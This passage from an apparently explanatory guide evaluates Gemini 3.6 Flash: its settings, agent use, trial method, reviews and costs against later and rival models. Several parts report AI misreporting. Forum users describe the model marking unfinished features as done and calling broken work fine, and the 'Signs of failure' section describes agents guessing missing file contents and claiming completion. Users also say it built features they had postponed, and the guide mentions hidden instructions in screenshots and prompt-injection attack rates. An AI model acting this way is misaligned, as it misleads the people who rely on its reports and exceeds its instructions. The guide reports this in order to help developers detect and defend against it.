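No thinking level rules out runaway reasoning. One of Jacey's calls at the minimal level used 62,916 thinking tokens, took 209 seconds and cost 48 cents, while the others at that level used no thinking tokens. This looks much like the spikes developers reported on 3.5 Flash in June. A call that reaches the model's limit of 65,536 output tokens costs about 25 cents at the introductory price, so an application that makes thousands of calls needs a lower output limit and a timeout.

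### Settings that no longer work

Google and Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* list several changes that can break an existing program:

| What the program sends | What happens | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| `temperature`, `top_p` or `top_k` | Google ignores the value | Delete it and give explicit rules or a fixed output format |
| A frequency or presence penalty | Error on Google Cloud | Delete it |
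| A pre-written start to the model's answer | Error | Describe the format in the instructions, or use structured output |
| `candidate_count`, which asks for several answers at once | Not supported | Send the request several times |
| A tool result that doesn't match the model's call | Error or an empty answer | Return one result per call, with the same ID and name |

Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each token, while `top_p` and `top_k` restrict the choice to the likelier tokens. Many programs set temperature to zero to get more consistent answers. On 3.6 Flash the setting has no effect, but these programs keep running and get no warning. Other companies' software may not reveal the problem either. EvoLink found in July that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, still listed temperature as supported. Google plans to make future models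 return an error when these settings are used, which is another reason to delete them now.

Explicit rules can restore some consistency. For example, if a program sorts support emails, its instructions can list the allowed categories and explain what to do with an email that fits two of them. Structured output makes the model answer in a set format, but the content can still vary between runs.

Developers often wrote the start of a model's answer themselves to stop it from adding an introduction. For example, a translation program might end its request with "Translation:", as if the model had written it, so that the model would continue with the translated text. Google instead recommends a standing instruction to output only the translation. Programs that send back a half-finished answer for the model to complete will get the same error. They should end the request with a user message asking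 the model to continue.

Google Cloud warns that asking the model to write structured notes, for instance in XML, before each tool call occasionally causes a `Malformed_Function_Call` error. Its preferred fix is to define an extra tool called `update` and have the model put its notes there. Asking for notes under plain Markdown headings, or not asking for any, also works.

Developers who store conversations themselves need to send the history back unchanged, including the thought signatures, which are encrypted records of the model's reasoning. Invalid signatures now cause errors on Google Cloud. Google's official software libraries handle the signatures automatically.

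### Changes in how it works

Gemini 3.6 Flash is less likely than 3.5 Flash to edit files when asked only for a diagnosis. A prompt such as "find out why the login page is slow" may therefore produce an explanation where 3.5 Flash would have made the repair. Developers who want the repair should ask for it. Google hasn't published how often unwanted edits occur, so developers who want only a diagnosis should still give the agent read-only access.

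A prompt for a small change can name the file and tell the model to edit it directly, to avoid extra diagnostic scripts. For design work, the prompt should give guidelines on fonts, colors, spacing and layout, and a screenshot of a page in the right style may also help.

Google Cloud also warns that the model's shorter reasoning can make it stop too early in long conversations with many follow-up requests. This is a serious drawback for an agent, because an unfinished job uses fewer tokens and can be mistaken for an efficient one. One precaution is to list the required results in the instructions and have the harness check that they all exist before marking the job finished.

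Google recommends short, direct prompts because elaborate ones written for older models can make Gemini 3 models overanalyze. With long documents, the question should come last, which also helps with caching.

### Computer use

The computer-use tool works as a loop. The application sends the task and a screenshot, and the model returns an action, such as a click, and a reason for it. The application carries out the action and sends a new screenshot. The model gives positions on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, so on a screen of 1,440 by 900 pixels, a click at (450, 120) is 648 pixels across and 108 down. The developer has to write or adapt the code that performs the clicks.

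Google says lower thinking levels are generally enough for routine automation, but screenshots can still use many tokens. Each screenshot takes 1,120 tokens, so an agent that adds one per step and rereads all the earlier ones will read about 5.7 million tokens of screenshots over 100 steps. That costs roughly 50 cents with full caching and $4.24 with none.

The computer use tool is in preview, and Google advises against using it for critical decisions, sensitive data or tasks where mistakes can't be undone. If Google's safety system marks an action, such as a payment, as needing confirmation, the application has to ask the user. A separate check scans screenshots for hidden instructions that could hijack the agent. It is off by default but should be on for an agent that visits unfamiliar websites. Google's September list of models for computer use leaves out 3.6 Flash, but Google DeepMind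 lists the tool as supported in preview.

### Managed agents

With a managed agent, Google supplies the harness and an isolated Linux computer, and one API call starts the job. *Gemini API Managed Agents* (Schmid and Cocirio, 2026) announced Gemini 3.6 Flash as the default model in July. Google's *Antigravity agent* now lists 3.8 Flash as the default, so developers who want 3.6 Flash have to select it in the agent's configuration.

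Google estimates that typical jobs on the current agent cost between 25 cents and $3.25, and complex ones up to about $5. It also reports that 50% to 70% of input tokens are typically cached. The earlier 50-step example assumed full caching. At 60%, it would cost $1.17 instead of 44 cents.

A developer can cap the tokens a job uses with `max_total_tokens`. When the agent reaches the cap, it stops with the status "incomplete" and can resume later with a new allowance. Cached tokens don't count toward the cap, so it isn't a strict spending limit. Developers can also add scripts, called hooks, that run before or after a tool call. For example, a hook could reject writes outside the project folder and return the reason to the model, which is much safer than relying on an instruction to stay inside the folder. Managed agents don't support computer use or structured output.

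### Using cheaper workers

Gemini 3.6 Flash can also direct other models. The hosting company Vercel describes a setup in which 3.6 Flash divides a task and gives limited pieces to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, such as reading a set of documents and extracting certain fields. In one of Google's demonstrations, Flash-Lite produced 25 web design concepts this way.

At full price, Flash-Lite costs a fifth as much as 3.6 Flash for input and a third as much for output. The discount on 3.6 Flash raises these fractions to two fifths and two thirds until the end of the year.

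Flash-Lite's default thinking level is minimal, but Google recommends medium or high for workers that call tools, because otherwise they may stop too soon. Jacey saw this happen in all three attempts at a three-step job, where Flash-Lite at minimal made the first two calls but never sent the final notification.

Flash-Lite's extra thinking can use up the savings. On the nine ordinary tasks, both models answered everything correctly, at a cost of $0.025 for Flash-Lite set to high and $0.023 for 3.6 Flash set to low. The introductory discount would reduce the 3.6 Flash figure to $0.012. On the three harder tasks, each model succeeded ten times out of 15. Flash-Lite cost less than half as much as 3.6 Flash at launch prices, but costs only about 5% less with the discount. Until January, a developer should test 3.6 Flash at low before building a system with two models.

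### Running a trial

Published averages may not apply to a particular application. On Jacey's nine tasks at medium, for instance, 3.6 Flash used 1.7% more output tokens than 3.5 Flash, despite the 17% saving on the Index. A trial needs five steps:

1. Choose about 30 tasks from recent work, in roughly the mix the application handles, and include some that the current model fails. Decide what counts as success before running anything.
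2. Fix the harness. Both models should have the same tools, instructions and limits, and an explicit thinking level.
3. Run every task at least five times on each model, alternating between them so that a slow day on the servers doesn't affect only one.
4. For each attempt, record new input, cached input and output tokens, the number of steps, the time taken and whether it succeeded. Record thinking tokens separately too.
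5. Compare the cost per solved task, including the cost of checking the work.

Repeated runs matter because results vary. In Jacey's test, thinking tokens varied by 6% to 51% for the same task at the same level, and some of the harder tasks succeeded once in five attempts. Running thirty tasks five times gives 150 attempts per model. Even if all the attempts were independent, a success rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus eight points, so a small difference between the models may be due to chance.

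Developers with old 3.5 Flash logs that include the original requests and results can repeat those tasks on 3.6 Flash without rerunning them on 3.5 Flash.

The following invented numbers show how a model can use fewer tokens and still cost more per solved task. Both models have the introductory prices of 3.6 Flash, so only token use and success rate differ.

| Invented example | Old model | New model |
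|---|---|---|
| New input tokens per task | 200,000 | 160,000 |
| Cached input tokens per task | 1,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Output tokens per task | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Cost per task | $0.45 | $0.33 |
| Successes in 100 attempts | 60 | 40 |
| Cost per solved task | $0.75 | $0.83 |

The new model uses a third fewer output tokens and a fifth fewer input tokens than the old one, and each attempt costs 27% less. But it solves fewer tasks, so each solved task costs 10% more. It would have to succeed in at least 44% of attempts to match the old model's cost per solved task. If checking each attempt costs another dollar, a solved task costs $3.33 with the new model, 38% more than the $2.42 it costs with the old one.

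### Signs of failure

It is worth reading the logs of the most expensive attempts and a few of the cheapest, because averages can hide problems that are obvious there.

The sign of a loop is rising input token use with no change in the project. The harness can stop a job after several identical calls or a fixed number of steps. A step limit won't catch runaway reasoning within a single call.

Unfinished work is easier to miss because it costs less. An answer may break off at the output limit, or the agent may stop normally after changing only eight of the ten files it was supposed to change, or leave out the last tool call. Work can also be cut short by timeouts, which Google DeepMind lists with occasional slowness among the model's known limitations.

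The most dangerous failures occur when the agent doesn't report an obstacle. For example, it may fail to open a file, guess its contents and describe the job as complete. Comparing the errors in the tool log with the agent's final message will reveal many of these cases. A trial can also include a task with a necessary file removed, which the agent passes only if it says the file is missing.

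## What reviewers concluded and why they disagreed

Reviewers of Gemini 3.6 Flash had much the same launch figures but reached very different verdicts. Those who compared it with Gemini 3.5 Flash mostly saw a faster, slightly cheaper model, while reviewers were mostly disappointed when they compared it with rivals or with Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google still hadn't released. Few of the verdicts from the first two days came from people who had run the model.

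### The case for speed and price

Artificial Analysis titled its review of Gemini 3.6 Flash "Halving Time per Task", but it also reported that the model was no more intelligent than its predecessor. The case for the model is therefore that customers get work of about the same quality in half the time, for a little less money. An engineer who gives an agent 20 average tasks in a row would wait 26 minutes instead of 54. The extra speed is worth very little for a job that runs overnight.

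Customers may have gotten lower speeds than Artificial Analysis measured. On launch day, a Hacker News commenter pointed out that Artificial Analysis showed output rising from 165 tokens per second on 3.5 Flash to 304 on 3.6 Flash, while limited early data from OpenRouter showed a rise from about 100 to 150. At OpenRouter's speeds, generating the output for an average Index task would take about 4.7 minutes on 3.5 Flash and 2.6 on 3.6 Flash, which is still 45% less time. Judging by the 165 figure, 3.5 Flash took 2.7 minutes per task in July because it had slowed down since May.

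Axios saw the release as part of a change in the market, in which companies cared less about benchmark records and wanted the best model at the lowest price. That explains why Google would release a model that was no smarter than the last one. But Axios compared 3.6 Flash's price only with 3.5 Flash's, which doesn't show that it was a good buy. A customer who cares mostly about price would also have looked at GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost less per token.

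Google also cited praise from customers it selected. Besides Hebbia and Harvey, the design software company Figma and the programming tools company JetBrains endorsed the model, according to APPSO's *Gemini 3.6 Flash正式发布，但网友笑得更大声了* (2026).

The JetBrains endorsement is the most specific. FullStack's *What you need to know about Gemini Flash 3.6* quotes Nick Frolov, head of product for JetBrains' coding agent, Junie. He called the model's coding and reasoning "close to Gemini Pro" and said it improved coding at low reasoning by 10–20% over the previous Flash generation. He didn't say how JetBrains measured this. If he meant Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Pro model then on sale, his comparison is less favorable than Google's own results, in which 3.6 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on all four coding tests.

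JetBrains also made 3.6 Flash the default model in Junie. This is better evidence than a quotation because the company tries every model on a private test set before using it there. But Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced it within weeks, and in August JetBrains' *Junie’s New Default Runs on Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) called the newer model "a clear step up".

### The claim that it was Google's worst model

The technology site Wccftech published the harshest press verdict a few hours after the launch. In *Google Just Released Gemini 3.6 Flash*, Saleem (2026) suggested that the model might be Google's worst to date, based mainly on its rank on the Intelligence Index, below Muse Spark 1.1, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.5. Saleem also quoted two posts on X by a user called leo, who wrote in one that "cheaper, older models" beat it on basically all relevant benchmarks.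 The article doesn't describe any tests by Saleem.

The ranking is accurate, but Luna and Muse Spark were only one point ahead. Taken literally, the headline is also wrong by the article's own measure, because Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came out the same day and scored 36. Leo's claim about cheaper, older models is more interesting, and the prices and scores that Google DeepMind published at launch make it possible to check:

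| Rival | Input and output price per million tokens | Results where the rival led | Results where 3.6 Flash led |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 and $6.00 | 4 | 4 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 and $6.00 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $3.00 and $15.00 | 5 | 4 |

Only Luna was cheaper for both input and output, and it split the results evenly with 3.6 Flash. Saleem cites Sonnet 5's lead on MLE-Bench, but Sonnet 5 cost twice as much per token, or a third more with a temporary discount. Grok 4.5 had cheaper output than 3.6 Flash but more expensive input. If both models use the same number of tokens without caching, Grok costs more when a job has over three input tokens per output token, as agent jobs usually do. Grok was only 13 days older than 3.6 Flash.

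Google chose these tests, so the even split may overstate its model's performance. Leo's claim is much better supported for office work and most kinds of coding, where all three rivals scored higher.

A different test can also reverse the ranking. AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmark* (2026), a developer's own coding benchmark published three weeks before 3.6 Flash launched, gave Gemini 3.5 Flash 93 out of 100, above GLM-5.2. Claude Sonnet 5 got 58 because its program would have crashed at the first real chat request. Saleem lists both GLM-5.2 and Sonnet 5 among the models that outrank 3.6 Flash. This is one person's benchmark and it doesn't cover 3.6 Flash, but it's a good reason not to choose a model by its place on one index.

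Horsey, writing for Geeky Gadgets, called the update incremental, relying largely on a YouTube channel, Universe of AI. That description is fair, since Google based the model on 3.5 Flash and released it two months later. The article's details are less reliable. Besides the mistake about 276 and 97 tokens, it reports minimal progress in coding, which fits the results on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench but not the 12-point gain on DeepSWE.

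### Which price to compare

Many critics on Hacker News compared prices per token. One dismissed 3.6 Flash as less intelligent and more expensive than GLM-5.2. Others replied that GLM had generated about twice as much output on Artificial Analysis' tests, that 3.6 Flash was about 15 times faster, and that it could work with more than text. A commenter put GLM's price at $4.40 per million tokens. If that is the output price, generating twice as much with GLM would cost $8.80 for every $7.50 spent on output from 3.6 Flash, not counting the cost of input.

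Willison (2026) made the same point about a later Gemini model. He thought prices per token weren't really comparable anymore, because what matters is how many tokens a model needs to reach a goal inside a harness.

By that standard, Sébastien had a strong objection to the launch. Google's whole argument was about cost, yet its announcement never compared the cost of the work with what rivals would charge for it. APPSO quotes an X user called Angel, who compared running costs and found 3.6 Flash more expensive and less intelligent than GPT-5.6 Sol at its medium setting. APPSO doesn't give the figures. If Angel is right, this is worse for Google than a low rank, because cost was supposed to be the model's strength.

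Longtime Gemini customers often compared 3.6 Flash with the much cheaper models they used to run. Several on Hacker News described moving from a retired Gemini model to a more expensive replacement, and some had left for DeepSeek or OpenAI. One thought 3.6 Flash "would be a great model at 3.0 flash pricing". At launch, it cost three times as much as Gemini 3 Flash for input and 2.5 times as much for output.

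The August discount addressed much of this. At the discounted price, 3.6 Flash costs 50% more than Gemini 3 Flash did for input and 25% more for output, and less than Luna did at launch for both. The launch-day verdicts on value therefore don't apply until the original price returns on 1 January.

### The missing Gemini 3.5 Pro

News of the Pro model's delay broke a few days before the launch. The newsletter TLDR AI (2026) says shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 4% after a report that Google was holding the model back to improve its performance, particularly in coding. By midday on launch day, the shares were down nearly 6% since 16 July, Axios reported. APPSO, citing Bloomberg and other media, says Google had updated the training data in late June without fixing the coding problem. It also repeats a rumor that Google had restarted training from scratch.

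Some reviewers judged 3.6 Flash as a substitute for the model they had been waiting for. Constantin (2026) complained in The Next Web article *Google launches Gemini 3.6 Flash and a Mythos rival* that Google had released three cheap models "but not the one that matters". A Hacker News commenter called it a "proof-of-life release". Geeky Gadgets had used the word "stopgap" in a headline before the model came out.

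The timing fits that theory, since Alphabet was due to report earnings the next day. Doshi also announced the next Flash model 23 days later. But Google was already releasing Flash models quickly, and had said before the launch that partners were testing an upgraded Flash alongside 3.5 Pro. The lower price and shorter output also addressed complaints developers had made since May. The release was convenient for Google, but it probably would have happened even if 3.5 Pro had been on time.

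The delay mattered more to investors than to someone choosing a mid-priced model. According to Sébastien, four banks in a row asked on the earnings call what Google would do about not having a leading model. Pichai replied, in effect, that everyone uses Flash, including Google, and that training for Gemini 4 had begun. Sébastien thinks this answer is defensible because Flash runs Google's products and cloud revenue had grown 82% in a year. He also thinks the banks had a point, since having the best model helps a company sell its cheaper ones.

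The people who doubted that 3.5 Pro was coming seem to have been right. Google said in its July announcement that it looked forward to releasing 3.5 Pro soon, but Google DeepMind's later list of announcements goes from 3.6 Flash through 3.7 and 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 without mentioning it.

### What people found when they ran it

The most informative early test on Hacker News came from XCSme, a commenter who runs a small benchmark site. XCSme found 3.6 Flash a bit smarter than 3.5 Flash but a bit more expensive to run, despite the lower output price. Its final answers were shorter, but it reasoned for longer. XCSme guessed that the savings appear on long jobs with many tool calls, which fits the DeepSWE figures and Jacey's finding that 3.6 Flash used slightly more output on short tasks. The benchmark's rankings are harder to trust because, as another commenter noticed, it placed 3.6 Flash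 at medium above GPT-5.6 Sol at high and Claude Fable 5 at medium.

Among the other commenters, maxdo liked the balance of speed, price and quality but wasn't sure the model was as good as Grok 4.5. Willison posted 3.6 Flash's drawings of a pelican on a bicycle without giving a verdict. One reader thought the 3.6 Flash pelican was about the best so far, while another pointed out that part of the bicycle's frame was missing and the rest went through the bird. Willison covered 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash on his blog but mentioned 3.6 Flash there only in passing, in August.

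The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the previous model in *Gemini 3.5 Flash Looks Good For How Fast It Is*. He judged it probably the best model at its speed and saw no reason other than speed to prefer it to Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. A similar verdict would seem to apply to 3.6 Flash, which is faster and has the same Index score, though he was writing two months before it came out.

Users on Google's developer forum were more negative. In the thread *Flash 3.6 Is WORSE than 3.5*, a user who has AI agents do nearly all the work on a personal project agreed that 3.6 Flash was faster, but wasn't sure it was cheaper, since it needed more attempts. The model also kept building features that the user had explicitly postponed. It once started on a battery monitor although the software was running on a virtual machine with no battery. This is only one user's experience, but Google had said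 the new model did less of this kind of unwanted work.

In *The 3.6 Flash model... it's weak at coding*, a user said the model had marked every task as done when one feature didn't exist. When asked where the feature was, the model immediately wrote it without noting that it had been missing. Another user said the model ignored obvious errors and reported that everything was fine, which 3.5 Flash had never done. Several participants preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though it scores lower on Google's coding tests.

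The same thread also has favorable reports. A developer writing a music composition app in Kotlin had noticed no decline and found the code pretty good. This developer worked in small steps, such as adding a module or fixing a bug, and liked that 3.6 Flash asked for permission less often than Claude Opus 5. Another participant came to like the model after giving it written rules and supervising it closely. The bad reports are mostly about skipped steps and poor reasoning, so the model may be better suited to small jobs with a clear result.

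The Chinese coverage was full of mockery. APPSO's headline means roughly "Gemini 3.6 Flash is officially out, but internet users are laughing even louder", and the article opens with a joke comparing Gemini's decline to watching a brother develop Alzheimer's. Its own verdict is more measured, concluding that the price wasn't low enough to make up for the gap in ability.

The two testers it quotes are less convincing. An X user called Balder considered all three of Google's new models worse than 3.5 Flash, complaining of odd Chinese word choices, wrong tool calls and terrible images and videos. But 3.6 Flash produces only text, and Google hadn't made Flash Cyber available to the public. Conor Dart had the model build a game in Antigravity and found the wood textures worse than before and the marble still unusable. That is a single test, although Google itself says evaluators preferred the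 styling of earlier models.

Antigravity may be responsible for some of these failures. A participant in the first forum thread argued that it spoils the output of any model and that a fair test should use the API. The user who started the thread replied that the complaint was about Antigravity, and that fully replacing 3.5 with 3.6 there would be a downgrade. Whether the model or Antigravity is at fault makes little difference to subscribers who work in Antigravity. Developers who use the API can't assume they'll have the same trouble. They could test for it by including an explicitly postponed feature in a trial task and checking whether the model implements it anyway.

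## How it compares with later Gemini models and cheap rivals

Google replaced Gemini 3.6 Flash quickly. Gemini 3.7 Flash came out on 13 August and 3.8 Flash on 2 September, both at the introductory price that 3.6 Flash now has. On Datacurve's DeepSWE leaderboard of 22 September, as *Gemini 3.8 Flash Tested* reports it, 3.6 Flash solves 47% of tasks, 3.7 Flash 65% and 3.8 Flash 74%. Four Gemini 4 models followed in October and November. These are the current prices per million tokens, from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*:

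| Model | Released | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, until 31 December | July to September | $0.75 | $0.075 | $3.75 |
| The same three, from 1 January 2027 | | $1.50 | $0.15 | $7.50 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November | $1.50 | $0.075 | $7.50 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | $3.00 | $0.15 | $15.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
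| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |

Carbon and Argon were half price until 30 November, so articles from the autumn understate their prices. Neon is the newest general-purpose model in the Gemini API. Google has since added only specialized ones, such as voice models.

Hydrogen is the Gemini 4 model closest to 3.6 Flash in price. With full caching, the 50-step agent job from earlier costs 44 cents on 3.6 Flash today and would cost 68 cents on Hydrogen if it used the same number of tokens. From 1 January, the job will cost 89 cents on 3.6 Flash and still 68 cents on Hydrogen, because Hydrogen's cached input is half the price. On 12 January, Google Cloud will start charging for writing to the cache, at $1.875 per million tokens on Hydrogen. If that replaces the normal input price, the job will cost 72 cents on Hydrogen.

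Hydrogen may not use the same number of tokens, though. Its default thinking level is high, and it also has a higher level called xhigh. Datacurve's September results predate all four Gemini 4 models, so they don't include Hydrogen's token use. According to Releasebot, Google replaced 3.8 Flash with Hydrogen as the default for managed agents, which suggests that Google trusts Hydrogen with agent work.

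The other Gemini 4 models are for harder work than most people would give 3.6 Flash. Argon scored 77.9% on DeepSWE in Google's own test at the highest thinking level, according to LLM Reference, only about four points above 3.8 Flash. Carbon's lead over 3.8 Flash is much larger on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long agent jobs, where Google DeepMind lists Carbon at 65.2% and had listed 3.8 Flash at 19.1% in September. On 18 November, Artificial Analysis found that Neon did slightly better than Carbon on the Intelligence Index and cost about 17% less per task. If that comparison used Carbon's introductory price, Neon now costs less than half as much as Carbon per task.

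### More steps and more tokens on hard tasks

The later Flash models did not continue 3.6 Flash's token savings. At the high thinking level, 3.8 Flash averages 143,000 output tokens per DeepSWE task. That is about 47% more than the 97,000 Google reported for 3.6 Flash, which was also measured at high if Jacey's account is right. Google says 3.8 Flash "works harder". *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) describes this as extra reasoning steps and repeated tool calls on complex tasks, and cites an estimate of roughly 30% more output tokens per task.

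However, more of those attempts succeed. Dividing output by the success rate gives about 193,000 output tokens per solved task for 3.8 Flash and 206,000 for 3.6 Flash, so the two models use about the same amount of output to solve a task.

The number of steps is a bigger concern. 3.8 Flash takes 166 steps per task, nearly twice as many as 3.5 Flash took in June, though it writes only about 860 tokens per step, compared with 3.5 Flash's 3,200. Each task costs $2.36, of which 54 cents is for 143,000 output tokens. The remaining $1.82, or 77% of the total, must be for input tokens.

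OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets the same 74% with 29 steps and 30,000 output tokens. Its list prices are more than 13 times those of 3.8 Flash, but it costs $4.43 per task, less than twice as much.

Gemini 3.7 Flash also used more tokens than 3.6 Flash, although its launch figures obscure this. Artificial Analysis reported that 3.7 Flash cost 40 cents per Intelligence Index task, 30% less than 3.6 Flash. That implies about 57 cents for 3.6 Flash, which is near the 50 cents measured in July at full price, so Artificial Analysis almost certainly compared the new model's discounted price with the old model's full price. At the discount both models now have, 3.6 Flash would cost about 29 cents per task, and 3.7 Flash would be 40% more expensive. The timing is also consistent with higher token use, since 1.7 minutes at 340 tokens per second comes to about 35,000 output tokens, compared with 23,000 for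 3.6 Flash.

A lower thinking level can make up the difference. At medium, 3.7 Flash scored 53 on the Index at 26 cents per task, while 3.6 Flash scored 52 at high. 3.8 Flash also does well at medium, solving 71% of DeepSWE tasks at $1.97 per task.

On short jobs, the newer model may even be cheaper. Ezz, who wrote *Gemini 3.8 Flash Tested*, ran five small tasks once on each model, including finding two bugs and writing a short program to a specification:

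| Model and thinking level | Cost of all five tasks | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (July, level not given) | 4.39 cents | 51 seconds |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | 4.78 cents | 74 seconds |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (medium) | 2.96 cents | 49 seconds |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (low) | 1.32 cents | 31 seconds |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.54 cents | 9 seconds |

The costs are at current prices. Every configuration got full marks on four tasks and did badly on the fifth, the question about recent models' prices described earlier. A single run is weak evidence, but these results don't suggest that short, well-defined tasks cost more with 3.8 Flash than with 3.6 Flash, as long as the setting isn't high.

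### Cost per solved task

The table below divides each model's average cost per DeepSWE attempt by its success rate. The January column assumes that token use stays the same and that the other companies keep their September prices.

| Model and thinking level | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved task, 2026 | Cost per solved task, January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max) | 53% | $0.10 | $0.19 | $0.19 |
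| GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | 67% | $0.61 | $0.91 | $0.91 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (high), estimate | 47% | $0.85–$1.30 | $1.80–$2.80 | $3.60–$5.60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (max) | 63% | $1.67 | $2.65 | $2.65 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (high), estimate | 65% | $1.80 | $2.80 | $5.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (medium) | 71% | $1.97 | $2.77 | $5.55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | 74% | $2.36 | $3.19 | $6.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra (medium) | 73% | $3.08 | $4.22 | $4.22 |
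| GPT-6 Astra (xhigh) | 74% | $4.43 | $5.99 | $5.99 |
| Kimi K3 (max) | 69% | $4.65 | $6.74 | $6.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 (high) | 73% | $6.08 | $8.33 | $8.33 |

The estimate for 3.6 Flash is 36 cents for output plus 49 to 94 cents for input. The input range is scaled down from the $1.82 input cost of 3.8 Flash, assuming 3.6 Flash takes 86 steps, as 3.5 Flash did. It is a range because input grows in proportion to something between the number of steps and its square. The estimate for 3.7 Flash is the cost of 3.8 Flash divided by 1.3, because output reportedly rose 30% between the two. Epoch AI's export has Datacurve's average cost for each configuration, which would be a better basis for decisions than these two rows.

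The success rates are well supported. LLM Reference lists 73.8% for 3.8 Flash and 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, both taken from Datacurve's data, and Google's launch table lists 73.7% for 3.8 Flash and 65.3% for 3.7 Flash. A second source, discussed below, confirms Luna's cost and is the only source for DeepSeek V4 Flash's cost. The other measured costs come only from *Gemini 3.8 Flash Tested*.

If the estimate is right, 3.6 Flash costs no more per solved task than 3.8 Flash, and perhaps a third less. That advantage holds only if failures cost nothing. If an engineer spends five minutes checking each attempt, at the earlier rate of $5 per check, a solved task costs about $13 with 3.6 Flash, $9.82 with 3.8 Flash at medium and $8.35 with Luna. 3.8 Flash also solves many tasks that 3.6 Flash would probably fail however often someone retried them.

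Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* says the model beats most larger frontier models on DeepSWE "only at a fraction of the cost". The claim is fair against Claude Opus 5, but it stops being true against GPT-6 Astra on 1 January, when 3.8 Flash at either level will cost more per solved task than Astra at medium.

The order is different on a harder test, the benchmark in Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026). It has 30 Android programming tasks, such as moving part of the Signal messaging app to a newer interface system, and each model attempts them five times in its own company's harness. In September, 3.8 Flash passed 8.0% of attempts, 3.7 Flash 7.3% and Luna 3.3%. The leaderboard didn't list 3.6 Flash. One run of all 30 tasks cost $34.50 with 3.8 Flash, $26.00 with 3.7 Flash and $13.50 with Luna, or about $14.40, $11.80 and $13.50 per solved task.

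Luna's large advantage on DeepSWE disappears here. Only five of its 150 attempts passed, so the true figure could easily be half or double. Still, a low-priced model is no longer cheap per solved task when most of its attempts fail. GPT-6 Astra passed 28% at about $45 per solved task, and someone with work this difficult might well prefer to pay that. The Flash cost figures may double in January if Google calculated them at the introductory price.

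### GPT-5.6 Luna and other cheap rivals

Nine days after 3.6 Flash launched, OpenAI cut Luna's prices by 80%, from $1.00 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6.00 to $1.20 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* and Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Comparisons that use Luna's old prices are therefore out of date. Even with Google's discount, 3.6 Flash now costs nearly four times as much as Luna for input and three times as much for output, and those multiples will double in January.

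Luna's 61 cents per DeepSWE task is at the new price. Together AI's *DeepSeek-V4 Flash 0731 vs GPT-5.6 Luna on DeepSWE* (2026), published a week after the cut, gives the same figure, based on Datacurve's records of individual attempts. Luna averaged 73,000 output tokens, and the record of an attempt typically grew to about 202,000 tokens. At the old price, the output and a single reading of that record would have cost 64 cents, which is more than 61 cents even without any rereading.

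So Luna solves 20 points more of these tasks than 3.6 Flash for less money. Three things could still rule it out.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* lists only text and images as inputs, while 3.6 Flash also accepts audio and video. Security is a more serious problem. In a test by the company Gray Swan, attackers hid instructions in material that an agent would read. Google's launch chart for 3.8 Flash, which Zeeb reproduces, shows these attacks succeeding 50.0% of the time against Luna, 9.2% against 3.7 Flash and 5.5% against 3.8 Flash. Google chose to publish this comparison, and it has no figure for 3.6 Flash, but a gap that wide should worry anyone whose agent reads web pages or strangers' emails. Together AI also found that 15% of Luna's failed attempts broke previously passing tests, so its changes need a full run of the existing tests.

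DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 is cheaper still, at $0.14 for input and $0.27 for output, according to Willison. It solved 53.3% of DeepSWE tasks at about ten cents an attempt, perhaps a tenth of what 3.6 Flash costs. Its six-point lead over 3.6 Flash is only slightly larger than the combined margin of error. It's slow, taking a median of 23 minutes per task compared with 16 for Luna. It scored 35% in JavaScript, which Together AI calls a "collapse", but DeepSWE has only five JavaScript tasks, too few to support that claim.

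Together AI, which sells hosting for open models like DeepSeek's, recommends running DeepSeek first and sending a task to Luna only when the result fails tests. It calculates that this would solve 78.9% of tasks at an average of 38.5 cents per task attempted, or 49 cents per task solved. The 38.5 cents consists of ten cents for DeepSeek's attempt at every task, plus 61 cents for Luna's attempt at the 46.7% that DeepSeek fails. But the calculation uses DeepSWE's hidden tests to identify failed attempts. A team adding a new feature usually doesn't have a complete set of tests for it yet, and would have to write them or have a person check the results.

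MiniMax reported in October that its newer M3.1 Flash scored 73.7% on DeepSWE, using the same harness as Datacurve. LLMBase's *Gemma 4 12B (Non-reasoning)* page advertises M3.1 Flash at $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output. If both the score and the prices hold up, M3.1 Flash matches 3.8 Flash at less than half the input price and a third of the output price. But MiniMax ran the test itself, and the prices come from a single European host, so a trial should come before any decision.

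### When Google will retire it

Google Cloud's listed retirement date for 3.6 Flash, 19 November, has passed. The model was still on Google Cloud's price list in late November, with prices for 2027, so it may still work there, but relying on it would be risky. Gemini 3.7 Flash retires on Google Cloud on 28 January 2027, the same day the reseller LLM Gateway expects to lose 3.6 Flash.

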